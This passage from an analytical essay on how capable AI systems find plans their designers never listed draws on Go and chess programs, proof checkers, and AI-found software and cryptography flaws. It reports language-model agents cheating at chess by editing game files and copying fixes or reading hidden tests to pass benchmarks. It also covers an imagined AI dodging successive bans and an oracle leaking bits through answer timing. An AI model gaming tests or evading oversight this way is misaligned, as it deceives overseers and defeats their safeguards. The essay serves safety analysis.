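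Two of the original papers give some of the missing background. Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced proper oscillators, but Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the other ten produced radios. The hallucination trick appeared on one of the five NetHack tasks, and when Klissarov and colleagues slightly reworded the instructions to the language model, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. These figures come from projects that had already produced a surprise, so they probably still overstate how often surprises happen.

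The selection also affects the balance between the two kinds. A case usually reaches a collection because somebody noticed something odd and then understood it well enough to describe it. Experts eventually explained most of the tricks, which is compatible with either kind, since the recognition test depends on what they would have expected before any explanation. But plans that produce the desired result through an unknown cause are easy to miss because they may look like ordinary successes. Thompson's circuit already looked perfect on the oscilloscope, and he found the unconnected cells only because he went on to freeze parts of a working circuit.

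## Games and mathematics, where every rule is known

Thompson's circuit relied on effects that a logic diagram leaves out. Board games and formal mathematics have no such hidden effects, because people wrote all their rules. If a program surprises its makers in such a domain, as Krenn's optics software did, it has found either a plan they had not listed or a consequence they had not worked out. These domains therefore show how far weak uncontainability can go by itself.

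### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, the DeepMind program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, which presses on an opposing stone from diagonally above. It played the move on the fifth line from the edge, although Go players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth.

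In an account collected by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls that some players thought the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake on move 37. According to a participant in the forum discussion *What was so great about move 37*, the live commentator Michael Redmond, a professional player, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. Staff at DeepMind's London office spent the next hour or two debating what the plan might be. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

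At first, experts did not expect the move to work, but they quickly changed their minds. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, soon called it beautiful. After the fourth game, a commentator quoted in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) said that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad.

The move was also less decisive than its fame suggests. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, writes in the forum discussion that modern programs rate it as a good move but not the only one, and that Lee's reply was fine. One recent KataGo network would choose it about a quarter of the time before any search. The developer doubts that anyone could really explain the move in words. The possible continuations are easy to see, but a player has to judge whether the resulting shapes will help over the next 50 to 100 moves, which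 neither people nor programs can work out by brute calculation.

This makes Move 37 harder to classify, but it fits weak uncontainability better than strong. A Go player can get a good estimate of the move's value without finishing the derivation, by having a strong program play the position out many times and counting the wins. Every one of those games follows the complete rules, whereas a chemist's approximation leaves out part of the physics. There is therefore less reason to call Move 37 a strong case by the standard that seemed reasonable in chemistry, which treats a regularity as unknown if no computer could ever finish deriving it. The professionals of 2016, however, had no such program to consult and had to rely on judgement.

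People can also undervalue a plan they already know about. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by making enormous bets, sometimes around $10,000 when the pot held about $100. The professionals knew such bets were possible but associated them with bad players. They lost even though the researchers gave them a log every evening of all the hands the program had held that day.

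A game against humans can involve unknown causes even if the players know every rule, because the rules don't describe how people will react. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players cannot talk. Playing Germany, which usually relies on armies, it built fleets and left its western border open to France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, says this worked because most people playing France did not see a German navy as a threat and didn't attack.

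### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had found

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether the world's best players could learn ideas the program had developed on its own.

To find the ideas, the researchers first compared the activity inside AlphaZero's network along the line of play it chose in each position with the activity along lines it rejected. They then looked for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger or weaker in the chosen line, and called each such pattern a concept.

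Most of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. For each concept, they first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it, trained that version on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. Requiring the earlier version to do badly at the start removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

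Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They solved one set, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
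|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. No comparison group tried both sets without the teaching, so some of the gain may come from easier puzzles, or from the players having learned to look for odd moves in general. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the second set but then chose another.

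The first round shows that even world champions miss most of these plans. The researchers asked them only to find moves, so the round didn't test whether they would recognise such a plan when shown it. The champions' comments after seeing AlphaZero's lines come closer to testing this. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", although one called a move "not natural".

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The position was then the same, except that Black's pawn had advanced one square. That advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would otherwise lose. The grandmaster had missed this but understood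 it once shown the lines, and every step follows from rules that beginners know.

### How Go players changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for the same kind of learning outside the laboratory. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move as 100 minus the percentage points it lost in estimated chance of winning, compared with KataGo's best move in the same position. They also recorded how soon each game departed from all earlier games in the database.

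The quality of Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the change, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

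Shin and colleagues found evidence that players had done more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality rose even among the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. One weakness of the main study is that KataGo judged the moves, so players could score higher just for playing more like KataGo.

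Some changes in human play may have begun before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games. This dependence began to rise around 2008, when programs weaker than AlphaGo were improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions, but their error rates still climb through the middle of the game, while those of the programs seem to stay low.

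Both the grandmasters and the Go players fit the weak kind of uncontainability, because nobody had listed the plans but people could learn to use them. Even after learning, people have not caught up. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength, while a successor to AlphaGo reached 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, a player 1,285 points behind should win about one game in 1,600.

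### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

That estimate assumes that strength in ordinary play predicts who will win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played an enormous number of practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network about any position. In real games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

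Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves, and trained another adversary. Without search, the patched KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player, and the new adversary won all 1,048 games against it. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo superhuman. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move and the adversary only 600.

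Yet amateurs can beat the adversary. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. A person who knows the trick can easily defend against it, and expert players have used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs.

Here the stronger side failed to foresee the plan. KataGo is the observer, and its adversary is the weaker program that Yudkowsky described, which searches where others do not. The plan breaks no rule and uses no hidden cause. Enough calculation would have exposed it, but KataGo often missed it even when searching 10 million positions per move. Human amateurs could see the danger at a glance. A weakly uncontainable plan can therefore be almost invisible to an observer whose habits of judgement happen to miss it.

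In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggests that its network learned to judge whether a group of stones is safe with a shortcut, passing counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. This would give the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. It fails when the group forms a ring, but such groups are rare, with a notable case in top professional play only every few years. Because KataGo learned from games against itself, its training did little to correct the shortcut.

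*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including one that KataGo's developer had already adopted, which was to add hand-made ring positions to a small share of its training games. The resulting networks could defend well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that made a bigger ring and won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, the newest they tested.

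For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo and its attacker for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it after using only about a quarter as much computing power as the defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind modern language models. A retrained adversary won 78% of games against it. The shortcut therefore cannot be due only to the original type of network, and they suspect that training by self-play is the cause.

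All three results are for defenders that searched 65,536 positions per move. The defences helped, because attacks took more computation and some failed against deeper search. However, the attackers kept finding new versions of the ring that looked almost the same to people but still fooled KataGo. Training against every known attack did not teach KataGo the general idea, which an amateur picks up from one example. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot take one back because a rule forbids repeating positions.

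### Proofs that people can trust without following

In Go, an observer can only estimate how good a plan is. But if we think of a mathematical proof as a plan for reaching a theorem, a proof checker can establish with near certainty whether the plan works.

Lean is a programming language that includes such a checker. The user writes the theorem and all its definitions in an unambiguous formal language, followed by a proof in which every step must follow one of a fixed set of rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the user writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, replaces 2a + 2b with 2(a + b), and cites the rule that permits the replacement. A small core program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The result doesn't depend on why the steps were chosen or on who or what wrote the proof.

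Proof checkers matter because AI now produces proofs faster than people can read them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) describes a release that contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. A proof checker catches such an error because the faulty step doesn't follow from any rule.

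About 45% of the manuscripts came with checkable code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). That leaves about 400 without it, which would take a referee more than seven years to read at one a week.

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows that people can come to understand a computer-checked proof. Roughly, the theorem states that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean has certified it, and Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts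 have gone through it and understood it. This is a clear case of weak uncontainability, because nobody had found the proof in many years of trying, but specialists could follow it once they had it.

Even when Lean certifies a proof, the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. Lean's main library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero, because this makes many proofs shorter. "1/0 = 0" is therefore a theorem there, and a reader who didn't know the convention could misread it. People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

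The checker may also contain a mistake. Kunčar and Popescu (2015), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, describe one in Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant. A user could define a set containing "true" and a value c, and define c as the claim that the set has more than one member. If c is true, the set contains only "true", so c must be false. If c is false, the set contains both "true" and "false", so c must be true. Isabelle accepted both definitions, so a user could prove any statement from the contradiction. They also gave a stricter test that rejects such definitions.

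Like KataGo's problem with rings, the flaw followed from published code, but nobody had worked it out. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by running important proofs through a second checker that someone else wrote, since two independent programs are unlikely to share a mistake. An AI that deliberately looked for such mistakes would test the checkers harder than honest users have.

### The proof oracle

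Yudkowsky's one-in-three chance of uncontainability applies to any superintelligence with richer options than a proof oracle. A proof oracle's operators choose a statement, and the oracle answers only yes or no to whether the standard axioms of set theory can prove it.

Suppose the operators add a checker that passes on a yes only if the machine has produced a valid proof. The machine then can't claim a false theorem. No general method can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, so a no means only that the machine did not supply one. Its only remaining choice is whether to hold back proofs it has found. If the operators ask about 20 provable statements, it can choose among 2^20, or about a million, patterns of yes and no, though every yes will be true.

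Arbital's *Real is rich* sets this threshold very low. A superintelligence that showed people its proofs would exceed it, because a proof is a long text that could affect its readers in ways that a simple "yes" cannot. One that could only play Go would too, because an empty board has 361 places for a stone.

Games support part of Yudkowsky's claim. Nobody can list all the plans of a superhuman Go program, even when it is confined to the board, so an estimate of one in three looks too low for weak uncontainability in games. But the claim is about acting in the real world, and AlphaGo's record offers little evidence about that because AlphaGo only chose points on a grid and its training never rewarded it for anything else.

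A proof checker verifies that a proof is valid, but it doesn't check what else the computer does while searching for one. The computer uses power, gives off heat and radio waves, and takes time. If its operators see each answer as soon as it arrives, and the computer can send it at any of 1,000 different seconds, the timing can carry about ten bits in addition to the one they asked for. The operators can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed hour, but only if they have realized that timing can carry a message.

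The rules of set theory are fully specified, but nobody has a complete list of what a physical computer can do. A list of channels that includes timing, heat and radio may still miss another, and a channel that depends on unknown physics could look harmless even when described.

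## Software agents and flaws nobody knew of

Programmers write every rule of a piece of software, just as people wrote the rules of Go. But a web browser has millions of lines of code, and nobody knows everything they permit. By 2026, language-model agents that could write code, run commands and read the results were working in such software every day. Their record shows what capable searchers find in a domain whose rules people wrote but only partly know.

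### Chess agents that changed the game

In 2025, the safety organisation Palisade Research told several language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human. The models acted by running commands on a computer, so they could also reach the game's files. According to Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence*, some of them started a second copy of Stockfish to help them, replaced their opponent's program, or overwrote the file that recorded the position. Overwriting the position could win because Stockfish resigned when it judged itself the equivalent of five pawns behind.

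Palisade recorded hundreds of games. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in about 10%, according to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing*. Only o1-preview won by cheating, in 6% of games, López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. Some attempts were clumsy. Klein points out that one position the models wrote into the file is a draw, if the study prints it correctly, because White's king can take Black's only remaining piece.

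These plans easily pass the recognition test. Anyone who knows that the chess position is stored in an editable file will expect editing it to help. When Palisade asked language models how they would win against a chess engine, the models suggested the same tricks, including patching the game script. A designer who had asked that question beforehand would have learned of most of these tricks.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated until the researchers told them that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", after which they cheated more than two-thirds of the time. A remark about the opponent can't have taught them how to edit a file, so they must already have been able to do it. Not every more capable model cheated unprompted. Klein reports that the release version of o1 did not alter the game, though *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*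 (2026) includes OpenAI's later model o3 among those that did.

### Reward hacking from one generation to the next

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend. If more capable models always used more unlisted plans, reward hacking should increase with each generation. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, checked this in 3,810 attempts that had passed tasks from five benchmarks. They used language models as judges, and counted an attempt as a violation only if the record showed a specific way round the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. (Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31.)

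The largest changes were on SWEBench Pro, where an agent has to fix a bug in a real open-source project. People had already fixed these bugs, and some copies of the projects still contained the fix in their version history, where an agent could find and copy it. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which Luo and colleagues found a violation. The first two rows for each company compare models on the same tasks.

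| Model | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% |

Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks that Opus 4.7 had passed without cheating, so the newer model was using openings that the older one had not used. Cheating rates then fell sharply in later models. Part of the drop comes from the comparison itself, because a model that stops copying an answer may fail the task and drop out of the count. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24, so this effect explains only about 7 percentage points of the drop. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment either. They did not give every model the same access to version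 histories and the network, and some of the later models may have had less opportunity to cheat.

Reward hacking therefore rose steeply for a while but did not keep rising with ability. Other tests also found that it does not simply follow ability. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and exploited none, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The training raised exploit rates by 32% to 170%. Longer reasoning also raised them, but only slightly and not in every setting. How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a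 survey of such tests, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale.

One of Luo and colleagues' repairs shows how easily a designer can miss a plan of this kind. An early patch closed the route through a task's version history, and repeating the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and in one of seven fresh attempts, the agent found and read it. The researchers knew what reading a hidden test would do, but they hadn't thought of that copy.

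### Old flaws in well-tested software

In the chess and coding tasks, designers had left open something they could easily have named, but software also contains flaws that nobody knows about. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of those its Claude models have found in open-source programs. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, counting every distinct crash or suspected flaw. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some of them without outside review, to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629.

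The oldest flaw that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD did not check where a reported range began. This was usually harmless, but if a single report both removed the only gap on the list and required a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and crashed.

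That combination looked impossible, because the range would have to begin both below the gap and above everything received so far. But OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers, which wrap around like a car's odometer. If a range began about two billion places from the real data, both comparisons came out true.

A programmer who had the code and a description of this report could follow the arithmetic and predict the crash. She would need no new facts about computers, since programmers have known for decades that fixed-size numbers wrap around. The flaw survived because nobody had done that calculation. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, is similar. The program used the number 65535 to mean "this position has no owner", but a specially made video could contain a real section with that number. Years of automated testing with random files had missed the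 flaw.

Anthropic's list includes 95 flaws with public entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It places 94 of them in established classes. The last is labelled "other", but its description matches a stack buffer overflow, one of the oldest types of flaw, in which a program writes past the end of a temporary storage area. Of the 95 flaws, 66 involve reading or writing memory outside the proper area or using memory after the program has released it.

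This concentration partly reflects what people look for. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors in part because an automatic tool can confirm them. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* reports that memory corruption makes up 50.1% of AI-found flaws from many sources, compared with 18.4% of all flaws catalogued in 2026.

The counts are also a poor measure of how dangerous the flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. But a minor flaw can be just as unexpected as a serious one, so severity does not affect which kind of uncontainability the flaws show.

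Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them. This is a stricter standard than the recognition test, because anyone able to find a flaw could also recognise it from a description. Mozilla doubts that future models will find kinds of flaw that people cannot understand, because people design software like Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about it. It adds that this could change if AI writes code that people cannot follow.

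### From a known flaw to a new type

These cases suggest a scale, according to how much the designers were missing.

| Step | What the designers lacked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A known flaw left unlisted | The thought that an agent would use it | Editing the chess position |
| 2. A new instance of a familiar type | The knowledge that this flaw was there | The OpenBSD crash |
| 3. A new type of flaw | Any category that covers it | Rowhammer, which people discovered |

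The first two steps are cases of weak uncontainability. An engineer who has not found the OpenBSD mistake lacks only a particular fact, like someone who doesn't know which of three doors is unlocked.

A new type of flaw still shows only weak uncontainability if engineers could derive it from rules they already know. Rowhammer is closer to strong uncontainability. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change bits in one row of a memory chip by repeatedly accessing the rows beside it, which disturbs it electrically. Others soon used this to take control of computers. A programmer who read such a program beforehand would have seen only instructions that, by the rules of software, leave the neighbouring rows unchanged. Like Thompson's circuit, Rowhammer relies on an influence between neighbouring cells that the logical description omits.

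None of the 95 catalogued flaws is like this, and Mozilla reports none like it among its 271. Luo and colleagues found that their existing categories covered most of the new openings that agents used. The best candidates for a new type come from cryptography, where a flaw can be in the mathematics and not only in the programming.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. After experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

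Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could use it in an attack, but they had not established whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK. If someone had shown them the symmetry, they would have known from their own theorem how it could be used, so the attack belongs on the second step. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) agrees that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics" and mostly applies well-known tools more thoroughly.

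The same model improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Earlier attacks had to try 256 possible values at one stage. The model found a way to fingerprint the data that gives the same answer whichever value is correct, so the attacker can skip the guess. The whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far too slow to use. The fingerprint is a new idea within a familiar line of attack. Recognising the plan took time, as it did with Krenn's ten-dimensional state. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the method was correct.

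Later results are harder to classify. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that the companies are withholding the methods and have not named the algorithms. In *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, Tangermann (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that one weakness affects elliptic curve cryptography, which secures much web browsing and messaging.

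These weaknesses could turn out to be a new type of flaw, but the companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, where there are no hidden physical causes to exploit. If specialists could follow the methods after enough work, the methods would show weak uncontainability, however surprising they were. As of early December 2026, no published flaw or cryptographic result from an AI system clearly belongs on the third step.

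### What an agent can do and what it does

How often an agent uses an opening depends on choice as well as ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models exploited their tasks much less often when the researchers told them not to exploit a particular feature, or allowed them to give up, although neither measure stopped it entirely. Such an instruction does not reduce a model's ability to use the opening. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in 21 games and found that how often a model exploited them in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

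Such a rate is the wrong measure for a designer who needs to know which plans are available to an agent. A model that rarely uses an opening can still use it, and the same may be true of a model that never has. In the AES case, for example, Mythos Preview at first declined to work on the problem because it judged an improvement impossible, and it ended one early run by concluding that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher told it several times to look for something new, and within days it had the key idea. A designer who had judged its abilities by the first runs would not have counted that attack among its available plans.

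### Plans that nobody notices

All these figures include only plans that somebody noticed. Luo and colleagues' software flags signs of known tricks, such as a search through version history or a connection to an outside website. Their judges then read every successful attempt, but treat it as honest unless they find evidence against it. If an agent passed a task by a route that the software didn't flag and the judges didn't understand, the judges would probably record an honest pass.

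This matters most for strong uncontainability. Suppose agents use 100 unlisted plans of the weak kind and 20 of the strong kind, and auditors notice 80% of the weak plans but only 5% of the strong ones. The auditors will record 80 weak plans and one strong plan. They may conclude that about one unlisted plan in 80 is strong, when the true figure is one in six. Nobody knows the real detection rates, and auditors cannot estimate them from the plans they noticed.

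Lists of software flaws have a different weakness, which is that they may not record when a flaw's cause surprised people. Reviewers reproduce a flaw before they confirm it, so a working demonstration would convince them even if they would never have expected it to work. They would then file the flaw by the damage it does, so an attack like Rowhammer could be listed as ordinary memory corruption.

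The descriptions of the 95 public flaws reduce this worry, because many name the mistake in the code, such as a missing check or a number that overflows. But those 95 are only about 2% of the flaws Anthropic has reported. Reviewers would probably also need longer to confirm and explain a flaw with an unfamiliar cause, so it would be among the last to be published.

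## What each kind does to guarantees that list plans

A designer who can't list all of an agent's plans may still have to promise that none of them will do harm. Common ways to support that promise are to forbid certain plans, permit only certain plans, have people review each plan before the agent acts on it, or prove that nothing the agent can do leads to harm in a stated world model. The first two are enumerative guarantees in the strict sense, because they rest on a written list. Reviewers instead look at plans one at a time, and a proof uses a model in place of the list.

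| Guarantee | Weak uncontainability | Strong uncontainability |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden plans | Fails, because harmful plans are missing from the list | Fails, and designers who saw a missing plan would see no reason to add it |
| List of permitted plans | Holds if designers have checked everything each entry allows | Holds only if no permitted plan does harm through an unknown cause |
| Human review of each plan | Holds if reviewers see the whole plan and have time to work it out | Fails, because reviewers pass a plan whose harm they do not expect |
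| Proof over a world model | Holds, because the proof covers unlisted plans too | Fails unless the model allows for the effects of the unknown cause |

All four also assume that the agent can't tamper with the safeguard itself, for example by editing the list.

### How an agent gets round a ban

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Its programmers make it smarter, and it discovers that giving people heroin would work better. The programmers catch this in time and subtract 100 points from the AI's score for any plan in which it gives someone heroin. After each penalty, the AI moves to a similar plan that no penalty covers.

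| What the programmers penalise | The AI's next plan |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the current list of banned drugs | Invent a new drug |
| The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | Build a separate machine that gives them heroin |
| Any machine forcibly giving people heroin | Pay humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs without consent | Advertise heroin so that people take it willingly |
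| An AI persuading people to use drugs | Go back to taking out the rubbish |

All seems well at this point. The AI then becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce huge amounts of their own opiates.

Every plan in the right-hand column is of the weak kind. The programmers need no new facts to see that advertising heroin would increase its use, but they didn't think of it until the AI did. The same is true of the last plan for anyone who knows that brains make opiates.

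Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, and expects it when three conditions hold.

- **The agent searches for results.** It chooses plans for what they achieve, so if one plan is blocked, a similar plan that achieves the same thing becomes attractive.
- **The domain is rich.** The designers can't be sure they have described every plan similar to the one they banned. In logical tic-tac-toe, they could ban the centre square and check that no other square does the same job.
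- **The designers can't state exactly what they value.** A chess program doesn't need a separate ban for each kind of bad move, because the rules define winning exactly. Nobody has such a definition of a good life.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko ran into a series of rule patches in the early 1980s. Lenat used it to design fleets for a naval wargame whose rules made each player hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships as tenders, so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had only ever done it in desperation. The organisers made the exchange slower from 1982, but by Lenat's account, their changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a fleet stay agile by having a damaged ship fire on itself and sink.

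A commenter on Arbital's entry objects that sensible engineers would never build a system to maximise one thing subject to a list of penalties, so the happiness story mainly shows that this design is hopeless. Yudkowsky replies that the problem arises for any system that picks the best of a rich set of plans, whether or not its designers wrote the goal down. The behaviour of coding agents in 2026 partly supports him. Nobody gave them an explicit formula with penalties, yet when Luo and colleagues closed one route to a hidden test, an agent found a readable copy of the test elsewhere.

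### Why a list that is 95% complete may remove none of the risk

Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 possible plans. Of these, 100 are harmful, and the same 100 score highest on the agent's goal. The designers block 95 of them.

If the agent picked plans at random, the list would cut the chance of a harmful plan by 95%, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000. But if the agent always picks the highest-scoring plan still available, it is certain to do harm with or without the list, because the five remaining harmful plans outscore all the harmless ones.

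For such an agent, the list is useful only if it is complete. Suppose the designers have the same independent chance of catching each harmful plan. If that chance is 95%, they will catch all 100 less than 1% of the time. At 99% they will succeed about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A single broad rule might catch many plans together, so independence is a pessimistic assumption, but a high catch rate per plan is clearly not enough. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from among the better plans, are an attempt to regain some of the random agent's safety.)

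Much depends on the assumption that the harmful plans score highest. If plans were ranked at random, the agent's highest-scoring plan would almost certainly be harmless even without a list. One reason to expect harmful plans to score well is that the goal leaves out something people care about, and an agent can often score higher by sacrificing whatever its goal omits. Another is that designers usually ban a plan after they catch the agent attempting it. The agent attempted that plan because it scored well, so similar plans probably do too.

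If one of the five missing plans works through a cause the designers don't know, they would leave it off the list even if someone described it to them. They would probably add it only after it did damage.

### Learning from the pattern of patches

Arbital argues that a broad instruction such as "make people happy, but not in any bad way", which programmers might hope would end the cycle, only sounds simple. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely irregular, and the boundary between good and bad ways of making people happy is probably even more irregular. An AI that could already draw this boundary exactly would not have needed the list of penalties.

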